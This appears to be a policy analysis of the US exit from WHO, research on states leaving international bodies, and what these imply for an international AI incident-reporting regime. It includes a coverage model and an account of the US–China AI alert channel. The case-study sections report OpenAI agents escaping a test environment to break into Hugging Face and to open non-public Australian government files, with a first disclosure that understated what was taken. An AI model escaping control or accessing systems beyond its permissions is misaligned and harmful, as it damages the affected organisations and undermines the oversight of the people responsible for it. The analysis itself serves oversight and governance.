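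The United States can save this money because other countries still fund the system that sends the warnings. The State Department official who defended the Ebola response said that the government had acted swiftly once WHO identified the outbreak. That defence is reasonable, but it means the US response began with an alert from the organisation the country had left. WHO also alerts poor countries that contribute almost nothing, so the United States is not the only country that gets more than it pays for. But it was by far the largest contributor, and if WHO's emergency teams shrink further, alerts will probably get slower for everyone.

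If the $2 billion system goes ahead, the saving disappears. If it does not, the United States will depend on WHO for news from most countries outside its bilateral agreements, with fewer of its own people able to ask questions early. The efficiency claim is therefore weak so far. The claim that cooperation continues is largely true for emergencies, although HHS's January statement suggested it would end.

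The United States is probably still a party to the IHR, and as long as it is, it also has a formal reason to expect warnings. If it left the IHR as well, it would have to rely on goodwill.

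## Whether other states follow and whether leavers return

Argentina is the only state that has followed the United States out of WHO, and no other government appears to have given notice as of late November 2026. Research on earlier exits would predict roughly this, since states seldom leave international organisations in groups. About half of the states that leave come back. The United States has left and rejoined several bodies, lately with each change of president.

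### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2026), records 488 exits since 1914 in a dataset of 198 countries and 534 organisations. The dataset includes only bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About a fifth of the exits were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. The other 387, up to 2022, were withdrawals, or three to four a year. The researchers found most cases by searching news archives, so they may have missed exits from minor bodies that no newspaper covered. They saw no rise in recent years, even though the number of organisations has grown.

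Legal scholar Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a party, and some withdrawals were administrative, as when a government left an old convention because it had joined the new version.

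Helfer's count leaves out agreements without an exit clause, so it would not include a departure from WHO. He discussed such cases separately, including Indonesia's exit from the UN in 1965 and the Soviet bloc's from WHO. In all his examples, the states came back within a few years and accepted the organisation's description of their absence as a pause.

### Who leaves, and why

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a state is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of other members and when its power is declining. They see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move, and they estimate that states carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

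The United States was certainly an outlier in WHO by 2025, but its exit does not look much like bargaining. President Trump's order also withdrew the country from the talks on new health rules, which a government that wanted better terms would have had reason to continue.

Researchers disagree about whether states leave organisations because those organisations have too much power. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites a study by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild that found more withdrawals from bodies with greater authority, and one by Dijkstra and Ghassim that found no link. The US government defended its exit from WHO partly on grounds of sovereignty, even though WHO has no enforcement powers.

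### Do exits spread?

Most exits involve one state with one grievance. When several exits happen close together, it is often because one government is leaving several bodies, as Canada did in the early 2010s to save money. Wars and other upheavals also produce clusters of exits, such as the Axis powers' departures from the League of Nations in the 1930s.

The exception that matters for WHO is that states become more likely to leave after a powerful state does. Eight more countries left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) after the United Kingdom did in 2012: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. The UK's exit may have made membership less valuable, or all nine governments may have had the same complaint and the UK acted on it first.

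UNIDO kept most of its members after the United States left in 1996, but lost eight after a later large departure. The US exit took away a quarter of its budget and forced it to cut staff and restructure. The UK and Germany then decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money.

The UNIDO exits were also slow. Only two of the eight countries had left by the end of 2013, and the last left in 2017. By that standard, it is too early to conclude that no other country will follow the United States out of WHO.

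#### Can an organisation survive the loss of a large member?

In their 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also estimated how a member's withdrawal affected the risk that an organisation would cease to operate the following year, using data on 485 organisations between 1909 and 2014. The average withdrawal had no measurable effect, and neither did several at once. But the exit of a founding member raised the risk roughly fivefold, while the exit of an economically powerful member was associated with a much lower risk.

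The United States is both a founder of WHO and its richest member, so the two results point in opposite directions, but neither should carry much weight here. The estimate for powerful members is extreme, probably because no organisation closed in the year after such a member left. Over the longer run, five of the 51 bodies that lost a powerful member did close. The founder result partly reflects organisations that were already failing, such as the International Tin Council, which could not keep tin prices up and closed in 1990. WHO has more than 190 members and a task that governments still want done, so its survival is not really in doubt. The study did not measure how well it can work on a smaller budget.

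### The response to the US exit from WHO

Argentina's government gave reasons similar to those of the United States. Perfil's *Argentina fuera de la OMS* lists criticism of WHO's conduct during the pandemic and arguments about health sovereignty. The government says Argentina left on 17 March 2026, but WHO's members have not recognised the exit.

Argentina stayed in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), and in March 2026 it joined a primary care alliance that PAHO runs with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Its sovereignty objection to WHO therefore did not extend to a regional body with binding membership. Argentina may trust PAHO more than WHO, or may value PAHO's practical help.

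Argentina may also have been following the United States rather than judging WHO for itself. Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the only votes against the UN's pandemic declaration in October 2026, and La Nación's *La Argentina rechazó una declaración de la ONU* (2026) described Argentina's vote as another sign of President Javier Milei's alignment with Washington. Israel is also close to the US position but has not left WHO.

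Rejecting the amendments is a smaller step than leaving WHO, and more governments took it, mostly for procedural reasons. Leaving would save most countries little money because their dues are small, and few have an agency comparable to the US CDC to rely on instead.

Among the remaining members, China's position has changed most clearly so far. The US exit made it the largest payer of membership fees, ahead of Japan and Germany, although it was far from the biggest contributor once voluntary contributions were counted, according to NDTV's *China Announces Candidate For WHO Chief*. In October 2026 China nominated Song Li, a maternal health official, to succeed Tedros, whose term ends in August 2027. A diplomat told Reuters that China wanted to fill the space the United States had left, according to The Straits Times' *China plans late entry into WHO leadership race, sources say*. At least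 six other candidates are running, and the Assembly will choose in May 2027.

Electing a Chinese Director-General would strengthen the US complaint that WHO defers to China. It could also give a later US president a reason to return, because the US rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in 2023 partly out of concern about Chinese influence.

### The US record of leaving and rejoining

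The United States left 12 international organisations between 1919 and 2011, and all of them survived. It rejoined six. Counting from when it announced each exit, it was away from the International Labour Organization for five years, INTERPOL for eight, the International Coffee Organization for 12, the body that oversees world's fairs for 16, UNESCO for 20 and a council on marine research for 52.

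Since 2017 the changes have come much faster.

| Body | First exit under President Trump | Return under President Biden | Second exit under President Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement | Took effect 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 | Took effect 27 January 2026 |
| UNESCO | End of 2018 | 2023 | Announced 2025, effective 31 December 2026 |
| UN Human Rights Council | June 2018 | January 2022, as an elected member | February 2025, after its seat had expired |
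| WHO | Notice in July 2020, never took effect | Notice retracted 20 January 2021 | Declared complete 22 January 2026 |

The length of each absence depended partly on the exit rules. The Paris agreement did not let a state give notice during its first three years in force, and an exit took effect a year after notice. The first US exit therefore took effect one day after the 2020 election, and the country was out for only 15 weeks. By President Trump's second term the three years had passed, so he could complete a second exit in about a year.

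States that leave other international organizations often return too. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated in 2026 that about half of leavers come back, while their 2024 article gave 40 percent for all states and 49 percent for powerful ones. These figures probably understate the eventual share, because recent leavers have had less time to return.

The 2025 book *Exit from International Organizations* reports that other states become less likely to sign treaties with a country that has withdrawn, although the material costs are limited on average. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt argues that withdrawal mainly damages relations with the other members of the abandoned treaty, which ratify fewer agreements with the leaver afterwards.

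### The 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026, two weeks before the exit from WHO, President Trump signed a memorandum on leaving 66 international bodies, about half of them parts of the UN. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the others are forums, funds and programmes. Some have no member states, such as the UN University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's analysis.

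The memorandum left out the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. It also left out the main technical and safety agencies:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes on warnings of nuclear accidents;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air safety;
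- the International Maritime Organization, which does the same for shipping;
- the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

The IAEA is the most relevant omission from the list for AI, because its absence shows that the administration can object to one international warning system and remain in another. The authors interpret the list as an "a-la-carte approach", in which the government leaves smaller bodies where it has less influence and whose work it dislikes. WHO does not fit that description well, since the United States had a lot of influence there.

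The US withdrawal list also includes a body that does safety work: ReCAAP, an Asian agreement on piracy whose main job is to share reports of attacks on ships. The 1992 UN climate convention is on the list too, which could make the next return to the Paris agreement harder. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so if the United States leaves both, a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Some legal scholars think the Senate's original consent would still be enough for this, but that is untested.

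### Was COVID-19 the real cause?

The exit from WHO may be weak evidence of how the United States will treat other organisations. The country was a member for 72 years before a president tried to leave, and he did so in the first months of a pandemic that killed an estimated 20 million people. The nuclear and aviation agencies, which nobody blamed for the pandemic, were not on the January list. If the pandemic is what turned the United States against WHO, a new AI body would start without that history.

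COVID-19 probably explains why WHO became a target. It cannot explain the exits from UNESCO and the Human Rights Council in 2018, or the decision to leave the Paris agreement, all of which came before the pandemic. The complaints about US dues and "unelected global actors" would also apply to many other bodies.

Even if the pandemic were the whole explanation, that would be limited reassurance about an AI emergency body. Governments set up such bodies for disasters and will judge them by how they handle the worst one. If an AI incident caused great harm and the central body had warned too late or seemed to protect the country where the incident began, a US president could make much the same case for leaving as in 2020.

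### What a one-term commitment would mean for AI warnings

The implications for AI here are inferred from the health case and from research on exits. The recent US record suggests that a great power might participate for only a single presidential term. If leaving required one year's notice and a new president gave it on the first day, the country would be out for the last three years of the term.

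Such gaps would do more damage to a warning system than to most treaties. A country that misses 15 weeks of the Paris agreement can still catch up on its emissions targets, but a warning is useful for only hours or days. If a dangerous AI model escaped its developer's control while the United States was absent, a later US return would not help the countries that should have been warned at the time.

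A notification regime that expected members to leave and return would need some parts to keep working while they were gone. Shared data formats are the easiest to maintain. If US companies and agencies kept recording incidents in the agreed format, the US government could resume reporting without rebuilding the system, and could share the incidents recorded during its absence.

Personal contacts are more fragile. The informal contact between US scientists and WHO that survived the exit was built on decades of joint work. Officials who handle AI incidents would have worked together for much less time, and most of them could change jobs within four years.

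Trust would be the hardest to preserve. An AI incident report might describe a security flaw that other people could exploit, or reveal how a company's model works. A government that expected the United States to leave again might withhold such details, or spend little on its own reporting. Helfer argues more generally that states have less reason to invest in complying with a treaty when they expect their partners to quit. Some caution would probably remain after the United States returned, since Schmidt's work suggests that the states left behind are the ones that become warier of new commitments.

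## How much AI emergency reporting would depend on two states

When the United States left WHO, the outbreak alert system lost its largest funder but few of its reports, because most outbreaks start in other countries. A US exit from an AI notification regime would mainly reduce reporting. In a simple model with assumed inputs, a US exit cuts the share of emergencies that states report from 80 to 32 percent for AI, but only from 80 to 76 percent for outbreaks.

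### Who learns of the event first

An outbreak can start in any country, and many people can notice it. Travellers carry the infection to countries with their own laboratories, as they did in the hantavirus outbreak on the *Hondius*. A government that tried to hide an outbreak could delay the news, but other countries would eventually find the patients.

One company often holds the early evidence of an AI emergency. If an AI model does something dangerous while its developer is testing it, the evidence is in the developer's logs. Outsiders may see damage without knowing its cause, or may see nothing. The government with authority over that developer is best placed to demand the logs.

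Some AI emergencies would not fit this description because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer has no logs of that use. If criminals in Brazil used such a model to attack banks in Portugal, those two countries would probably find out before the developer's home state did. A reporting regime would depend less on the states where developers are based if more of the harm came from published models.

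### The share of frontier AI in the United States and China

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading AI states are those with jurisdiction over most of these companies, currently the United States and China. The size of their lead depends on how it is measured.

One measure of this dependence is each country's share of computing capacity, meaning the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI used customs records, which can miss smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the 10 percent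 figure excludes all of them, China's share is closer to 15 percent.

Epoch AI found that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This figure is based on who owns the chips, not where they are. A US company's data centre in Norway would be subject to both governments' authority.

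Chips are an imperfect guide to where emergencies would begin, because most of them probably do not serve frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. The United States has a smaller lead in models than in chips. Epoch AI reports that it developed over half of the known large-scale models and China a quarter, while the European Union developed 45 models and the United Kingdom 42.

The most capable models come from fewer countries. Since 2023, every model to lead Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI data up to August 2026, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

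### A model of coverage

Coverage here means the fraction of AI emergencies that at least one state reports. Each state adds its share of events multiplied by the chance that it reports an event that began under its jurisdiction:

coverage = sum over all states of (share of events × chance of reporting)

If 60 percent of AI emergencies begin in the United States, 30 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere, and every participating state reports 80 percent of its emergencies, the share of all emergencies reported is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 80 percent. If the United States leaves and reports nothing, the share falls to 32 percent. If China also leaves and reports nothing, it falls to 8 percent.

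If the United States accounts for 5 percent of outbreaks, slightly more than its share of the world's population, coverage without it is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Suppose the affected countries also have a 0.3 chance of detecting an event themselves, whether or not the home state reports it. An event in a participating state then goes unnoticed only if it is neither reported nor detected, so the chance that it is noticed is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. For an event in a state that has left, the chance is 0.30.

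| Who takes part | Coverage from reports alone | Coverage with detection by affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All but the United States | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| All but the United States and China | 0.08 | 0.36 |

Detection by affected countries considerably reduces the loss, but nearly half of all AI emergencies would still go unreported after a US exit. The same calculation for outbreaks gives a reported share of 0.83 without the United States. That is probably too low, because clinics and foreign laboratories are likely to notice far more than the assumed 30 percent of serious outbreaks.

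### Which assumption matters most

The shares of events are assumptions, because nobody has counted AI emergencies by country. As a check, Epoch AI's figures for models and chips can replace these shares, keeping the reporting chance at 0.8 and assuming that affected countries detect nothing.

| Basis for the shares | US | China | Others | Coverage without the US | Coverage without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
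| Assumed split | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Number of large-scale models | Over 0.50 | 0.25 | Under 0.25 | Under 0.40 | Under 0.20 |
| Computing capacity added since 2022 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Models at the top of the index since 2023 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assumed US share of reports falls between the US shares in the model count and the chip count. The assumed Chinese share is higher than China's share in either count, so the estimate probably overstates how much more reporting would be lost if China left as well as the US. If only the most capable models could cause an AI emergency, a US exit would leave the regime with no reports. That is an extreme case, since a model seven months behind the most capable ones can still do harm.

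Changing one input at a time by 0.2 in each direction shows how much each matters. The baseline is the version with detection by affected countries, in which a US exit lowers coverage by 0.34, to 0.52.

| Input | Range | Coverage left after a US exit | Coverage lost through the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of events | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.41 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| Chance that affected countries detect an event | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.39 to 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.24 |
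| Chance that a participating state reports | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.42 |

The US share has the largest effect on how much coverage an exit removes. The remaining coverage depends most on whether affected countries can detect events themselves. Governments can do little about the US share, at least for some years, but they can fund detection.

Two of the model's simplifications bias its results in opposite directions. One assumes that a state that has left has no chance of reporting, which is too low because US patient information still reached WHO months after the exit. If informal contacts kept the US chance at 0.2, coverage after the exit would be 0.61 instead of 0.52.

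A chance of 0.8 while the United States takes part is generous. For the US government to send a report, the developer must notice the event and tell the government, and the government must pass the news on. Each of these three steps would have to work about 93 percent of the time to give a chance of 0.8. If developers told the government about only half of the events they noticed, and the other two steps each worked 90 percent of the time, the US chance would be about 0.4. The US exit would then reduce reporting by half as much, but only because US membership had brought in fewer reports to begin with.

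### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two incidents in 2026 show how news of an AI event travels. Both involved AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing or training. Neither caused harm on the scale of an emergency.

Hugging Face is a US company that hosts AI models and datasets for users around the world. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

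| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI is running the test in which the attack begins |
| 11 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The 9 July date comes from the German technology site Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The victim stopped the attack within two days of detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. By then the agents had apparently been active on the open internet for several days.

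Hugging Face could see the harm but could not tell which developer's agent had caused it. Its co-founder Clément Delangue said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Gokmen's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (2026), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. OpenAI had the evidence in its own records. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI later found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack.

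The authorities learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that report came before OpenAI's announcement. No government is known to have identified the source before OpenAI did, or to have warned other governments.

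Regulators acted only afterwards. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, asked OpenAI and Anthropic, another US frontier developer, for details of their incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests on unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

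The victim and the developer were both American, so the incident did not test whether one government would warn another. If the same attack hit a company in Kenya, the Kenyan government could report an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, and a central body could ask every state with frontier developers whether the agent came from there. The United States would be the most likely source, but it would have no duty to reply if it had left the reporting system.

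### The Australian government websites

The other incident did cross a border. An OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

Most of the dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in chronological order.

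| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the files | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | Services Australia |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cyber security authorities |
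| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear | The central government |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* mentions the report to the Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

News of the breach took about three months to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the incident and another four weeks to send an email, and the Australian government then took nine days to pass the email upwards.

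A notification regime modelled on the health regulations would not have shortened the first eight weeks, because no government can report an event that the developer has not found. It could have shortened the four weeks only if OpenAI had to tell the US government and the US was a member of the regime. The nine days are the easiest part to fix, because an AI counterpart of the IHR focal points would not have left the message unread until the next day's sweep of a public inbox.

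OpenAI's first message was also wrong, or at least incomplete, on one point. In the email of 10 September, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement later that month, reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early reports are often wrong, so a first notice needs updates, as under the IHR. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

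The US government does not appear to have played any part in the warning. OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency itself, and Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A company can warn a foreign government without its own government's help, so a US exit would not necessarily stop all warnings. But OpenAI chose when to write and to whom, and no international rule required it to write at all.

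OpenAI probably took four weeks to send the email after the finding because the breach had done little damage. If an agent had shut down a hospital, the company would probably have called within the hour. The limited damage does not explain the eight weeks before the finding, when OpenAI did not know about the breach.

### What the cases say about detection

Australia's systems did not notice the breach. Albanese said the government's investigation would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's review, rather than the agencies, uncovered the breach and activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, though in one of those three cases the material appears to have been public already.

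Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company whose staff watch their own systems closely. The 0.3 chance of detection is therefore a guess, and two cases can't confirm it or rule it out. It looks too high for quiet intrusions into government websites and may be too low for attacks that break something. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. A breakdown of who noticed each one first would be a much better basis for the estimate, but none appears to be public.

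The cases also cast doubt on the assumption that detection and reporting are independent, because events that are hard for the developer to notice may also be hard for the victim to notice. In the extreme case, victims detect only events that the home state would also have reported. Coverage then falls from 0.86 to 0.80 with every state taking part, but only from 0.52 to 0.50 after a US exit, so this problem barely affects the conclusion.

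More hopefully, one victim's discovery exposed several incidents that nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face's discovery led OpenAI to review its earlier tests and training, which revealed the Australian breach. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its AI models had entered other organisations' systems. The model leaves out this effect, so the 0.3 understates the value of detection by affected countries. The effect still depends on developers being willing to search their own records and publish what they find.

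### Would the leading states stay for the warnings?

There is a serious argument that the United States and China would stay in an AI regime because they have the most to gain from it. They have the most AI systems, data centres and companies that a rogue agent or a criminal could attack. In the Hugging Face case, one US company's agents attacked another US company. Each government would also want to know quickly about an accident at a developer in the other country, so as not to mistake it for a deliberate attack. Their planned incident channel suggests that both see some value in such warnings.

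The model roughly estimates that, if every state took part, the US government would report 48 percent of all AI emergencies to other states and learn of 32 percent from them. China would report 24 percent and learn of 56 percent, and all other states together would report 8 percent. The United States would thus give more warnings than it received, and the gap might be wider for new kinds of failure, because these are likely to appear first in the most capable AI models.

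A state that gives more than it receives could still benefit from membership, because the warnings could be worth more to it than the burden of reporting. But it would compare membership with what it would have after leaving. If it would still get the warnings, it would lose very little by leaving, and even a small reporting burden would be enough reason to leave.

The WHO case suggests that warnings keep coming after a state withdraws, since the United States still received them during the hantavirus outbreak. An AI body could in theory cut off states that do not report, but the threat would not be very credible. If an agent from a US developer were attacking hospitals in Europe, European governments would need the US government's help to stop it. If a Chinese model threatened US power grids, withholding the warning from the United States could let the damage spread to other countries' networks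 and markets.

Reporting also has drawbacks that a leading state might want to avoid. A report can expose sensitive details and bring legal trouble. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it faced questions from Brussels and a lawsuit in California, which its spokesperson said "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem common to all the major developers. A US government that wanted to protect its companies from foreign regulators could easily decide to receive reports and send none. At the Sydney hearing, however, Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and other countries. If a rule applied to every developer, OpenAI would at least not be the only one reporting.

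Reciprocity is a stronger restraint between the United States and China than between either of them and other countries. If the United States stopped reporting, China could stop too, and the US government would lose warnings about the 24 percent of events that China would have reported. All other countries together could withhold reports of only 8 percent. This may be one reason an incident channel between the two governments is easier to agree on than a global regime, and might last longer.

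A channel between two governments does not help third countries, though. If the United States and China warned only each other, the rest of the world would learn of 8 percent of AI emergencies from official reports, or 36 percent counting its own detection, the same as if both had left a global regime. Australia, where an American company's AI agent entered a government system, would have been outside the channel.

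## What the leading AI states have accepted and refused

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has agreed to warn anyone else. The US government has repeatedly refused to give international bodies a role in governing AI, while China has proposed new ones. As of early December 2026, the two governments had published no rules for their warning channel, and there was no public sign that either had used it.

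| Arrangement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| Vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Joined | Joined |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |

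### What the United States has refused

In February 2025, three weeks after President Trump ordered the exit from WHO, his government declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 60 countries signed the non-binding declaration, which called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United Kingdom also declined, saying the text was too unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit gives the best indication of the US reasons. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

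At the United Nations the US position hardened over six months. In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly set up, without a vote, a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. A US diplomat called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN.

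The panel can only publish assessments of the evidence, not regulate companies or demand information from governments, so the US objection extends beyond binding rules. That objection resembles Kennedy's complaint about WHO, that advice from an international body is hard to resist even when nobody has to follow it.

Yet about a week after that vote, the United States joined more than 80 other countries in endorsing the declaration of the next AI summit, in New Delhi, which contained only voluntary commitments. Kratsios repeated at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The administration is therefore willing to endorse a multilateral text, at least a mild one that creates no obligations to any institution.

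President Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and that the United States would not let it happen, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. VOA reported that he called the technology "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed careful handling. On the same day, President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

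The US position on AI has changed with the presidency, as it did on WHO. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China.

### The incident channel with China

The alert system began as a US proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, four days before the presidents met in Washington, and that it left out export controls on chips. The offer indicates that the US government does not oppose every form of international AI warning.

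| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent proposes an alert system |
| 24 September | China's commerce ministry says the two sides have held a first AI dialogue |
| 25–26 September | Each government announces the channel and a further dialogue |
| 10 November | Bessent says that the two countries are establishing the channel |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
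| 27 November | Reported date of the next dialogue |

#### Two accounts of one agreement

The US and Chinese governments issued separate statements, and there appears to be no text signed by both. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. Its sentences on the channel closely match the American ones, but the surrounding text differs.

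The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, summarising the White House fact sheet, reports that the new term is for "applicable technologies", without specifying which ones. If US officials took it to mean only the most capable models and Chinese officials took "AI" to mean all models, they could disagree about whether a given incident belonged in the AI safety channel.

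The two sides have also described the work differently. Bessent expects them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. China's September list mentions only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

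#### The missing terms

Beyond Bessent's promise of prompt notice, little about the channel is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing published on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. For health emergencies, the IHR settle the first two questions by requiring a focal point in every country and setting four written criteria for what to report.

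The lack of criteria could make the channel least useful when the two governments need it most. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without a shared idea of what deserves a warning and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and started probing American power companies, a message saying so would help only if US officials believed it. They would have more reason to do so if earlier messages about smaller incidents had been accurate. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust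 might slow even these.

Starting with vague terms makes agreement easier. Two rivals can agree on a phone line in a week, while defining "serious incident" might take a year and would force each to say what it considers dangerous about its own models. But a vague promise is also easy to keep, because a government that stays silent about an incident can always say it was not serious enough to report.

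#### Did the November exchange take place?

As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that the US-China AI dialogue planned for 27 November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set that date and were preparing the meeting within their trade talks. Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng had chaired the September round. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the meeting as due that month and proposed that it discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

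The governments may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. A delay would not necessarily be a bad sign, since United Daily News also reported that the September agreement called for a meeting in the last quarter of the year, which would allow one in December.

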